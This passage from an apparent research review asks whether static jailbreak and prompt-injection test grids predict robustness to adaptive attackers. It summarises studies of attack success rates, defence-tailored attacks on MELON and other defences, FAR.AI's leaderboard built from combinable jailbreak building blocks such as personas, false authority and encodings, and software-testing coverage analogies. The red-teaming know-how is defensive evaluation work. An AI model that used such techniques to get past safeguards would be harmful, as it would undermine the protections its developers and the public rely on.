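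After one round, the attack success rate was 0 per cent against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1 per cent against Gemini. After 15 rounds, it was 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 per cent respectively. Across all contests, it rose from 0.3 per cent in the first round to 5.1 per cent by the fifth and 11.4 per cent by the fifteenth, and it was still rising when the contests stopped.

We can't tell from these figures alone whether the attacker learned from earlier attempts or just had more tries. If each of fifteen independent tries had a 0.32 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 4.7 per cent of the time, well below 11.4 per cent. But the first-round rate is based on only three successes, and the data are also consistent with a true rate of 0.9 per cent. At that rate, at least one of fifteen tries would succeed about 13 per cent of the time.

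Jain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on three scenarios, in which every attacker had the same limit of 15 attempts but only some could see their earlier attempts and the replies. The attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none.

This is the clearest evidence here that feedback itself matters, but the experiment is small, and removing the history hid both the replies and the attacker's own earlier attempts. An attacker without history may therefore have written much the same message fifteen times. A third group that saw its own attempts but not the replies would show how much the replies contributed. The benefit also depended on the attacker, since Opus won 11 of the 13 contests and GPT-5.4 won two.

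Letting the defender see the earlier rounds reduced the attack success rate from 57 to 31 per cent, with the attacker's instructions unchanged. A company that can link attempts by the same person may therefore be able to reduce the attacker's advantage.

### Knowing the defence

An attacker can also gain by designing the attack around the defence, as Tramèr and colleagues did with image classifiers. On Llama 3.3 70B, the evolutionary search broke MELON 76 per cent of the time without a description of how MELON works. When Nasr and colleagues added a full description, the rate rose to 95 per cent. The search received feedback in both cases, so the extra 19 percentage points came mainly from the description.

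*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, using 100 prompt-injection cases and white-box access. Plain injected instructions succeeded 56 per cent of the time against the undefended Vicuna agent and 9 per cent against the Llama one, and most of the defences lowered these rates. But attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than half the time against all eight.

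Zhan and colleagues also tested two defences with attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the undefended agent. One defence blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other paraphrases incoming text before the agent reads it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) uses the same kind of test and calls it non-adaptive.

| Defence and agent | Optimised without the defence | Optimised for the defence |
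|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter, Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Improbable-text filter, Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama | 8% | 54% |

Each attack in this table came from a long automated search, so the gains of 26 to 52 points can't come from comparing a search with a single try. The searches did differ, though. For example, the attack on paraphrasing optimises two pieces of text instead of one, which takes more computing.

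### Saving the attacks that worked

A benchmark designer could collect successful adaptive attacks and add them to a grid, with less work than adapting attacks to each model. Jain and colleagues tested whether such attacks still work when reused. They took 62 successful sequences of messages and sent each one, unchanged, three times to each of the three models. A sequence worked again 67 per cent of the time against the model it had originally beaten and 12 per cent of the time against the other two.

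The success rate also depended on which model the attack was transferred from. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. If a benchmark took its attacks mainly from contests with Gemini, GPT-5.4 would look much safer than Gemini, partly because nobody had adapted the attacks to GPT-5.4.

### Defences that have held up

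The most promising result from 2026 comes from RETA, a defence by He and colleagues. Before each action, the model reasons about whether the action follows from the user's request or only from something it has read. The team had a second model write prompt injections, with an extra reward for kinds of disguise it hadn't used before. They then trained the defended model on the successful injections, rewarding it for ignoring the attacker, finishing the user's task and reasoning properly.

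Six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA an average of 2.9 per cent of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.8 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest reached 7.5 per cent on Qwen and 5 per cent on Llama. The models still completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before, with the rate falling from 61.9 to 60.8 per cent for Qwen and from 48.5 to 45.4 per cent for Llama.

The variety of the training attacks seems to matter. When the team trained Qwen only on fixed attacks, the evolutionary search still succeeded half the time. Training on the second model's attacks reduced that to 17.5 per cent, and the complete method reduced it to 7.5 per cent. In some of the remaining failures, the model correctly labels an instruction as untrustworthy and then carries it out.

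There are good reasons to wait for outside tests of RETA. Its developers ran these attacks themselves, and the 7.5 per cent rate comes from three cases out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be nearly 20 per cent. Their search also often failed against an undefended model. It broke MetaSecAlign only 25 per cent of the time, while the search by Nasr and colleagues broke a larger model with the same defence 96 per cent of the time. The target description that He and colleagues gave their evolutionary search is also generic and doesn't mention RETA's reasoning step. Against MELON, that kind of knowledge raised the attack success rate by 19 percentage points.

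In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain and colleagues had some success with a simpler defence, a paragraph telling the model to trust the original material over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41 to 26 per cent. In two scenarios where the attacker faked some authority, successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In a scenario about leaking another user's password, the attacker won 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph. The attacker could learn from the model's replies, but the team reports no attempt to design an attack specifically to get around the paragraph.

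CaMeL and IPIGuard make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an instruction hidden in an email arrives too late to change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, and He and colleagues left them out for similar reasons. The protection comes from the design, so it doesn't depend on which attacks a tester tried, much like the proofs that exist for some image classifiers. But the design also limits what the agent can do. For example, it can't plan how to carry out the tasks listed in an email without reading the email first.

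## Do grid scores at least rank models and locate their weak spots?

Even if a grid score understates the risk from adaptive attackers, it could still rank models correctly and show developers their models' weaknesses. The most detailed evidence comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which published a ranking of AI companies' safeguards in July 2026.

### A test that combines 67 building blocks

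*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares four companies' flagship models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The harmful requests fall into five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

Most grids apply one attack operator at a time, but this test combines them. The team collected 67 building blocks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote most of them because companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate publicly. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document. Another 21 are augmentations, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, which make the model more likely to comply. The rest are 17 transformations, such as encodings, and six follow-up messages with fixed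 wording.

A variant has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up. These rules allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team sampled 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, built another 500, also spread evenly over the core strategies. The red-teamer chose the other building blocks from experience of what usually works.

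There are 360 harmful requests, 72 in each domain. Running every variant on every request and all four models would take 2.16 million prompts, so the team used a three-stage filter and applied it separately to each combination of variant, model and domain:

| Stage | Requests in the domain | Share that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A variant that passes the third stage counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. Three automated judges score each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and a reply counts as a success only if all three scores are high enough.

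### Random and expert variants

The table shows how many variants were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain:

| Model | Random, of 1,000 | Expert, of 500 | Expert rate ÷ random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |

Both pools rank the models in the same order, with a tie at the top. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in either pool. Of the two weak models, Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini 3.1 Pro among the random variants, but only 1.7 times as many among the expert ones. A customer who relied on the random pool would have chosen correctly between them but overestimated the difference.

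Timm and colleagues could also estimate the main effect of each building block from the random pool, because the blocks vary independently there. The five blocks that the expert used far more often than chance all raised the success rate. Five that the expert left out had almost no effect or lowered it. A developer could therefore have learned from the random pool alone which techniques to work on first. Some blocks helped the attacker against both weak models in every domain, while others helped only in some domains.

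At least one other ranking has the same models at the top and bottom. In August 2026, *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026), from the security company F5, put Claude Fable 5 first on F5's own leaderboard and Grok 4.5 last. However, leaderboards can agree because they use similar well-known attacks. For example, the safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) uses common adversarial techniques and leaves more sophisticated ones to future versions.

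FAR.AI promised to add new models as companies release them, but these are July's results and don't cover later flagships such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How much does a correlation of 0.93 prove?

Timm and colleagues also checked whether the two pools found the same weak spots. They took Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains, which makes ten pairs, and ranked the pairs by average attack success rate, once for each pool. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The formula is

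ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. With ten pairs, a correlation of 0.93 means that the squared differences add up to about 12. Two unrelated rankings would average 165.

Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively. This is evidence that a cheap random test can predict where a more skilled attacker will succeed. But large differences between models and domains could produce most of the agreement. Suppose both pools rank biology last for both models, Gemini's other four domains in the middle, and Grok's other four at the top, but order the domains within each group at random. The correlation would still average 0.87. So a correlation of 0.93 is only weak evidence that the pools agree on smaller differences, such as whether Grok is weaker in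 chemistry or explosives.

There are also only ten pairs. If they were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.7 to 0.98, but they come from just two models, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The two pools also share the same 67 building blocks, requests and judges, so neither can reveal a weakness that none of the blocks can exploit. The expert chose the variants in advance and did not tailor them to any model or domain, so these attacks are static too. The correlation therefore shows that scores on one static test predict scores on a better static test, but not that they predict how well an adaptive attacker would do.

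Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that search against the target. They note that such attacks can work especially well on the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. But they say searching attacks cost too much to run across so many variants and requests. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, acknowledges that the test is not the hardest possible.

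### Which domain is weakest?

FAR.AI also expresses robustness as a price. The simplest method divides the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. Their imagined attacker tries random variants in turn, tests each on eight requests, and continues to a test of 103 requests only if at least half of the eight succeed. The estimate is roughly

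cost = price per query × queries per variant × variants tried before one works

and it rises if the successful variants are near-copies of each other, because an attacker is then less likely to come across one.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

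Grok 4.5 takes less effort to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro in all four domains where the random search found anything. The ranking of the models also stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula.

The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed in this table, but FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls it Grok's weakest domain, at $24, apparently based on the simple method. The second method gives less weight to near-copies and to variants that barely pass the 75 per cent threshold, so Grok's cyber jailbreaks may have been numerous but similar or unreliable. The two methods would give a developer opposite answers about which domain to repair first, even though both use the same random search.

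The only clear result about where the weak spots are concerns biology. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either weak model, and both models blocked most plain biology requests before starting to reply. In chemistry, Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked less than 3 per cent of the technical requests in this way.

### What zero successes in 1,000 means

No random variant was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share p of all possible variants worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − p)^1000. To find the highest share that is reasonably consistent with the result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

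(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3 per cent

This is the 95 per cent upper bound, which statisticians often estimate as three divided by the number of tries. In a space of 100 million variants, 0.3 per cent is about 300,000. The true number may be zero, but the random search can't rule out 300,000 universal jailbreaks made from these 67 building blocks alone. The 500 expert variants are more likely to work, but because there are fewer of them, the bound for variants of that kind is 0.6 per cent.

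Results for Grok 4.3, an older model, show how a random search could miss real jailbreaks. In biology, 10 of the 500 expert variants (2 per cent) were universal jailbreaks. If random variants were 12 to 26 times less likely to work, as they were for the two weak flagships, a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 20 to 45 per cent chance of including no universal jailbreaks.

The bound of 0.3 per cent also assumes a simple random sample, but the team spread the variants evenly over the core strategies. If some strategies allow many more combinations than others, the 300,000 figure could be too low or too high. Each strategy had only about 43 random variants, so the upper bound for any single strategy is about 7 per cent. An attacker who suspected one strategy was promising could concentrate on it.

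The judges also made mistakes. The team had people label 600 replies, mostly from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the judges had wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the safe replies and missed 23.6 per cent of the harmful ones. If these error rates were the same for every variant, a variant would need to succeed about 98 per cent of the time to get a measured success rate of 75 per cent. As with the MLCommons judge, the rates must vary, because 385 expert variants passed against Grok 4.5. The judges probably miss borderline replies more often than blatant ones. Even so, some variants that succeed on 80 or 90 per cent of requests may have failed the test.

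The 600 replies included 100 each from two strong models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review none of these 200 was a real jailbreak. The judges therefore don't seem to have missed many harmful replies from those two models. The team did not label any replies from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A zero also means only that no tested variant was a universal jailbreak. A variant that works on 60 per cent of requests does not count, but it could be enough for an attacker with one request. GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the cyber requests at least once in ten tries even without a jailbreak.

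The price for these models is also a bound. Timm and colleagues put it at more than $14,200 and say they are 95 per cent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. But this is a minimum for the average cost, and a single attacker could spend less. If three variants in every thousand worked, the average would be $14,200, and an attacker who tried variants at random would have a 63 per cent chance of finding one for less. The figure is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, so it can't be used to tell which of them is best defended.

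This is a limitation because the two strong models seem to work differently. Claude Fable 5 blocked every plain request in all five domains before the model could reply. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked most of the biology and cyber requests this way, but fewer than 20 per cent in the other three domains, where it relied on the model's own refusals or on later checks. An adaptive attacker might get past one of these arrangements much more easily than the other, but the leaderboard gives both models the same result.

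FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, reflects this asymmetry. To meet it, a model's safeguards must stop any known or easily found combination of the building blocks from reliably producing help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls a passing result "a floor, not a clean bill of health", since a model that meets the standard may still be insecure.

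### Rankings when attacks take several turns

Cisco's report *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with iterative attacks over several turns on 15 models. The attack success rate ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 per cent for single messages and from 7.89 to 88.30 per cent for iterative attacks. Iterative attacks succeeded more often than single messages against Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, by over 54 percentage points, but less often against three versions of Amazon's Nova.

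The ranking changed even at the top. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-message rate, 2.19 per cent, but its rate under iterative attack was 11.16 per cent, and at least one other model did better. GPT-5.4 had a single-message rate almost as low, 2.74 per cent, but its rate under iterative attack was 24.68 per cent, more than twice that of Opus. Single-message scores can separate a model at 2 per cent from one at 60, but the small difference between these two models gave little indication of how they would compare under a longer attack.

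The studies of prompt-injection defences by Nasr and colleagues and by He and colleagues allow another rough check. The rank correlation between static and adaptive attack success is 0.74 for the seven defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.69 for the seven on Qwen3-4B. Static tests therefore seem to give some information about how defences rank against adaptive attacks, even though some defences with very low static attack success did badly against adaptive ones. But with only seven defences in each study, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.95.

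### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. They can try whatever they like and learn from each attempt, so this is much closer to a measure of adaptive attack than a grid score is. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart.

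Xander Davies, who works on this testing, gave the underlying times in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The older model took about 10 minutes to jailbreak and the newer one over seven hours. The 10-minute jailbreak used a public attack that the team already knew. A grid of known attacks would probably have caught that weakness and ranked the two models correctly. The grid might not distinguish a model that takes seven hours to jailbreak from one that takes seventy, since known attacks could fail against both.

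The times also varied by domain and by company. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes this to companies' investment in protecting particular domains. FAR.AI's random search also found that biology was the best-defended domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results from a static test and from adaptive experts match at least on that broad pattern. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. AISI doesn't name the models, so we can't compare its times with the leaderboard's ranking.

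A model's general ability is a poor guide to its robustness. AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a competition in which people attacked a range of models, and Davies compared the results with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but capability accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Scores from a safety grid should at least correlate with robustness more strongly than that.

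Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the team's skill and on which attacks the team already knows. Experts also improve with practice, so a model might take less time to jailbreak only because the team tested it later. By December 2025, AISI had jailbroken every model it had tested. More recent AISI work doesn't update these times. For instance, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of hacking ability with the models' cyber safeguards switched off.

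Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports on another government test, from spring 2026, in which covert testers from the US Government Accountability Office got feasible attack plans from all four products in under 12 hours each. These were probably older models than FAR.AI's flagships, and one attack plan is not a universal jailbreak. But the products of the two companies that did best on the leaderboard also failed against persistent human testers.

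### What a direct test would need

To find out whether a grid predicts robustness to adaptive attackers, researchers would have to test the same models with both the grid and adaptive attackers, then compare the rankings. The grid scores should come first, and the attackers shouldn't know them, because a team that expects a model to be weak may try harder to break it. The attackers should also be free to use techniques outside the grid. If they can only recombine the grid's techniques, the two rankings will agree partly because both tests use the same techniques.

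Each model needs the same settings in both tests. Cisco found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered the success rate of iterative attacks against it by 44.83 percentage points. If evaluators don't record that setting, a difference it causes between the two tests could look like a failure of the grid.

Such a study also needs many models. If the observed correlation between grid scores and adaptive results were 0.7, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.8 to 0.99 with four models, from 0.4 to 0.9 with 24, and from 0.5 to 0.8 with 54. The test would be even less informative if several models scored zero, because tied scores can't show which of those models is more robust.

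More than one team should attack each model, because the adaptive results contain chance variation too. Statisticians describe the reliability of a measure on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how well repeated measurements agree. The highest correlation that a study can expect to observe is

√(reliability of grid × reliability of adaptive test)

If the grid has a reliability of 0.9 and the adaptive test has a reliability of 0.5, their scores would have an expected correlation of only 0.67, even if the grid predicted true robustness perfectly. Researchers who didn't repeat the attacks might wrongly blame the grid for the low correlation.

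Testing whether grid scores locate a model's weak spots requires separate adaptive attack results for each domain. Researchers should compare domains within each model, because pooling models can produce a high correlation from the differences between models alone. They should also check whether grid scores predict weak spots better than a simple guess, such as that every model is strongest in biology.

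Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already has some of the necessary data. It publishes results for 54 models on private benchmarks of jailbreaks for chemical and biological misuse. The company also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models and adapt as they go. In the November 2026 competition, which included 24 models, success rates ranged from 0.3 per cent of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Researchers could calculate the rank correlation between the benchmark and competition results for the models that appear in both.

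The result would still need careful interpretation because Gray Swan uses its competitions as a source of attacks for its tests, so the benchmarks and the competitions are not fully independent. The success rate per attempt also averages over thousands of people with very different skills, whereas the danger may come mainly from the best of them. It would be better to predict how many attempts the strongest participants needed to break each model.

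## What has software testing learned about coverage and finding faults?

Software engineers have studied for decades whether tests that exercise more of a program also find more of its faults, a question much like the one about safety grids. They can study this directly by planting faults in a program and counting how many the tests detect.

### Every line run and the fault missed

Coverage is the share of something, such as the lines of a program, that a set of tests exercises. Suppose Mrs Hill has a program that divides eight grams of salt equally between bowls of soup. She normally makes two bowls, adds two for guests and takes away two if her family is out:

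```
bowls = 2
if guests:
    bowls = bowls + 2
if family_out:
    bowls = bowls - 2
salt = 8 / bowls
```

A test with guests present and the family out runs every line of the program, achieving 100 per cent statement coverage, and the program correctly returns four grams a bowl. Branch coverage also requires each "if" condition to be true in some test and false in another. A second test, with no guests and the family at home, meets that requirement, and the answer is again correct. But with no guests and the family out, the program divides by zero and crashes.

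Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations of settings that the tests include. Two-way coverage requires tests of all four combinations for every pair of on/off settings, so those tests would catch the crash here. In a larger program, they could still miss a fault that occurs only with a particular combination of three settings.

Each kind of coverage has a rough equivalent in a safety grid:

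| Coverage | In a program | In a safety grid |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Every line runs | Every operator appears in some prompt |
| Branch | Every decision goes both ways | The grid has prompts with and without each operator |
| Two-way | Every pair of settings occurs in every combination | Every category meets every operator, and operators also meet each other |

Most grids have only part of two-way coverage, because they don't combine operators.

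Grid coverage also differs from code coverage in two ways. First, a program has a definite number of lines, and a tool can count how many ran. The designers of a grid write their own list of operators, so 100 per cent coverage means only that they tested everything they listed. Second, a line of ordinary code does the same thing whenever it gets the same values, while a language model may refuse one wording of a request and answer another. A single prompt is therefore enough to count a cell as covered, but it shows little about the other prompts that belong there.

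### Does more coverage find more faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. They built 31,000 test suites by choosing at random from the tests the developers had written. They also made thousands of faulty copies of each program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition. They measured a suite's effectiveness as the share of mutants that made at least one of its tests fail.

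Suites with more coverage caught more mutants. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement) was between 0.79 and 0.95, depending on the program. But suites with more coverage also contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. It dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, depending on suite size, and to roughly zero for Joda Time.

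They also measured how thoroughly each suite tested the code it ran by counting only the mutants in that code. For the database program HSQLDB, suites with more coverage did worse on this measure, with a correlation of −0.35 when suite size was ignored. These suites ran a lot of code but caught few of the faults in it. A safety grid can have the same problem if its designers add cells but put only one or two weak prompts in each.

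Stricter kinds of coverage didn't help much. The suites ranked almost identically by statement coverage, branch coverage, and a more demanding measure similar to the one the United States aviation regulator requires for the most critical aircraft software. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that developers can use low coverage to find under-tested code but shouldn't use a coverage figure as a quality target.

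Rahul Gopinath and colleagues presented a different result at the same conference. In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), they compared suites across many open-source projects, rather than many suites for one project, and found that statement coverage best predicted how well a suite detected mutants. Adding suite size to their model did not improve its predictions.

Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on the disagreement. Their 2020 paper with Chen and colleagues, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, argues that drawing random suites of a fixed size is a misleading way to control for size. Developers write tests to exercise more of the program, and the suite grows as a result. Holding size constant may therefore remove part of the benefit researchers want to measure.

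There is a statistical problem too. In one example, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect a particular fault, so a random tenth of the tests will include at least one of them 91 per cent of the time. Nearly all the suites succeed, which leaves little variation for coverage to explain. The highest possible correlation between a normally distributed score and a yes-or-no result is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

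where p is the share of suites that detect the fault and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. With p at 0.91, even a perfect relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.56. This limit applies to studies of one fault at a time. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of thousands of mutants, so the objection about how developers write tests is the stronger one against their study.

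Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults in their own experiment. They picked tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it added coverage, and compared the result with the same number of random tests. On average, the tests picked for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. But coverage soon stopped being useful for choosing more tests, because a fairly small suite already covered everything that the full suite did. When they cut suites down to the tests needed for coverage, many no longer detected the fault.

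Together, the two sides of this dispute suggest that a grid designer has good reason to write a new prompt when a cell is empty, but shouldn't stop testing just because every cell is full.

### Do coverage and bug counts rank tools the same way?

A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of test inputs and checks for crashes. Most modern fuzzers save any input that reaches new code, then modify it to make more inputs. Researchers often compare fuzzers by coverage, because bugs are rare and a good fuzzer may find none in a well-made program.

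Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination of fuzzer and program. Coverage and the number of bugs found rose together during a run, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. But the rankings of the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found had a correlation of only 0.50. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the measures usually gave different winners on 10 to 20 per cent of programs.

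The higher correlation shows that a fuzzer finds more bugs as it covers more code, and the lower one shows whether the fuzzer that covers the most code also finds the most bugs. Safety grids could have a similar gap. If each company's new models do better than its old ones on both a grid and adaptive tests, the two scores will rise together, but the grid might still rank the companies' current models wrongly.

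A follow-up study makes the grid look more promising. In *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) suspected that the bug counts themselves gave unstable rankings. They randomly split the programs into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and measured how well the rankings agreed, repeating this up to 10,000 times. They used FuzzBench, the Google platform from the 2022 study, and Magma, a benchmark with 138 known bugs.

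| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the programs predicted the ranking of fuzzers by bugs found on the other half better than bug counts did. Given the reliabilities in the first two rows, we can expect a correlation between coverage and bugs of at most about 0.56 for FuzzBench and just under 0.7 for Magma. Noise could therefore explain all of the disagreement between the two measures on FuzzBench and most of it on Magma. These estimates are rough because each platform has only eight or nine fuzzers, several of them closely related.

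Human attacks on a language model resemble bug counts in this respect, since successes can be rare and depend on who is trying. A grid with thousands of prompts might therefore predict the result of a large adaptive test better than a small adaptive test would. But the grid would have to measure roughly the same quality as the large adaptive test, and a stable ranking doesn't show that it does. The fuzzer result also depends on the programs tested. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, 2022) found that rankings change substantially with the programs and starting inputs. For example, the fuzzer AFL would rank higher on a benchmark with larger programs.

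### When dividing inputs into cells helps

Partition testing means dividing all possible inputs into separate cells and testing a few from each. A safety grid does this with prompts. One test per cell would be enough if every input in the cell behaved the same way, but real cells usually contain inputs that behave differently.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared partition testing with picking the same number of inputs at random. For random tests, the chance of finding at least one failure follows the formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ, where θ is the share of inputs that fail and n is the number of tests. If cell i has failure rate θᵢ and gets nᵢ tests, the probability for partition testing is

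P(partition) = 1 − ∏ (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

Suppose there are 10,000 possible prompts, 100 of which get a harmful reply, and the tester can afford 100 tests. The tester can pick them at random or divide the prompts into ten cells and run ten tests in each. The result depends on the cells:

| How the 100 harmful prompts are distributed | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| No cells, prompts picked at random | 63% |
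| Ten equal cells, ten harmful prompts in each | 63% |
| Ten equal cells, all the harmful prompts in one | 65% |
| All in a small cell of 200 prompts | 99.9% |
| All in a large cell of 9,100 prompts | 10% |

Partition testing gains little when all the failures are in one of ten equal cells, because that cell gets only a tenth of the tests. It does very well when the failures are in a small cell, because that cell gets far more tests than its size would justify. It does badly when the failures are in the large cell, because 90 of the 100 tests go to the small, safe cells.

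Hamlet and Taylor found the same pattern when they varied the settings of an earlier simulation. Random testing was always at least 80 per cent as effective as partition testing. They concluded that partition testing has an advantage only if it puts more tests where failures are likely. A tester who already suspects a weak spot can put more tests there, but dividing the inputs into neat categories is not enough by itself.

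*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) shows mathematically that partition testing is never worse than random testing when all cells are the same size and get the same number of tests. Otherwise, it can be many times worse. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) describes a safe rule for cells of unequal size, which is to give each cell tests in proportion to its size. Under this rule, the large cell in the last row of the table would get 91 tests instead of ten, and the chance of finding a harmful prompt would go back up to 63 per cent.

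Safety grids usually give each operator the same number of prompts. SORRY-Bench, for example, has 440 for each of its 20 operators. But there are far more ways to build a role-play around a request than to put it into Morse code. Equal numbers make sense if the operators with few variations, such as Morse code, are the dangerous ones. If the remaining weaknesses are in unusual kinds of role-play, the grid barely tests them. Sampling each operator in proportion to its number of variations would help little, because nobody knows how many role-plays are possible.

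Training a model on known attacks can also turn a good partition into a poor one. Hamlet and Taylor point out that once developers have fixed all the faults a set of tests was designed to find, passing those tests no longer means much. If a developer trains a model to resist a grid's operators, failures in those cells become rare, but failures elsewhere may remain.

Dividing inputs into cells also makes it harder to show that failures are rare, a problem Hamlet and Taylor call "divide and founder". If about 3,000 random tests produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 inputs fail. Showing the same for each of 20 cells takes about 3,000 tests per cell, or 60,000 in all.

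Nair, James and colleagues (1998) defend partition testing in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, arguing that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong. Gutjahr (1999) shows that it compares better with random testing when the tester is uncertain about the failure rates. Suppose one cell has 9,100 prompts and nine cells have 100 each. Every prompt in one of the ten cells gets a harmful reply, and the tester considers each cell equally likely to be the failing one. One test per cell is certain to find it, whereas ten random tests find it only 19 per cent of the time because nearly all of them fall in the large cell.

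A grid is a sensible way to look for weaknesses when nobody knows which technique will work, but it is much less useful for proving that the weaknesses are gone.

### Covering every pair

Testing every combination of settings is rarely practical. The United States standards institute, NIST (1998), considered experimental designs as an alternative. Statisticians need fractional designs that let them estimate the effect of each factor, but a software tester may only need each combination to occur once, since a single crash can reveal a fault. A covering array of strength t is a set of tests in which every combination of settings of any t factors appears at least once.

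Four prompts are enough to cover every pair among three operators:

| Prompt | Role-play | Encoding | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | On |

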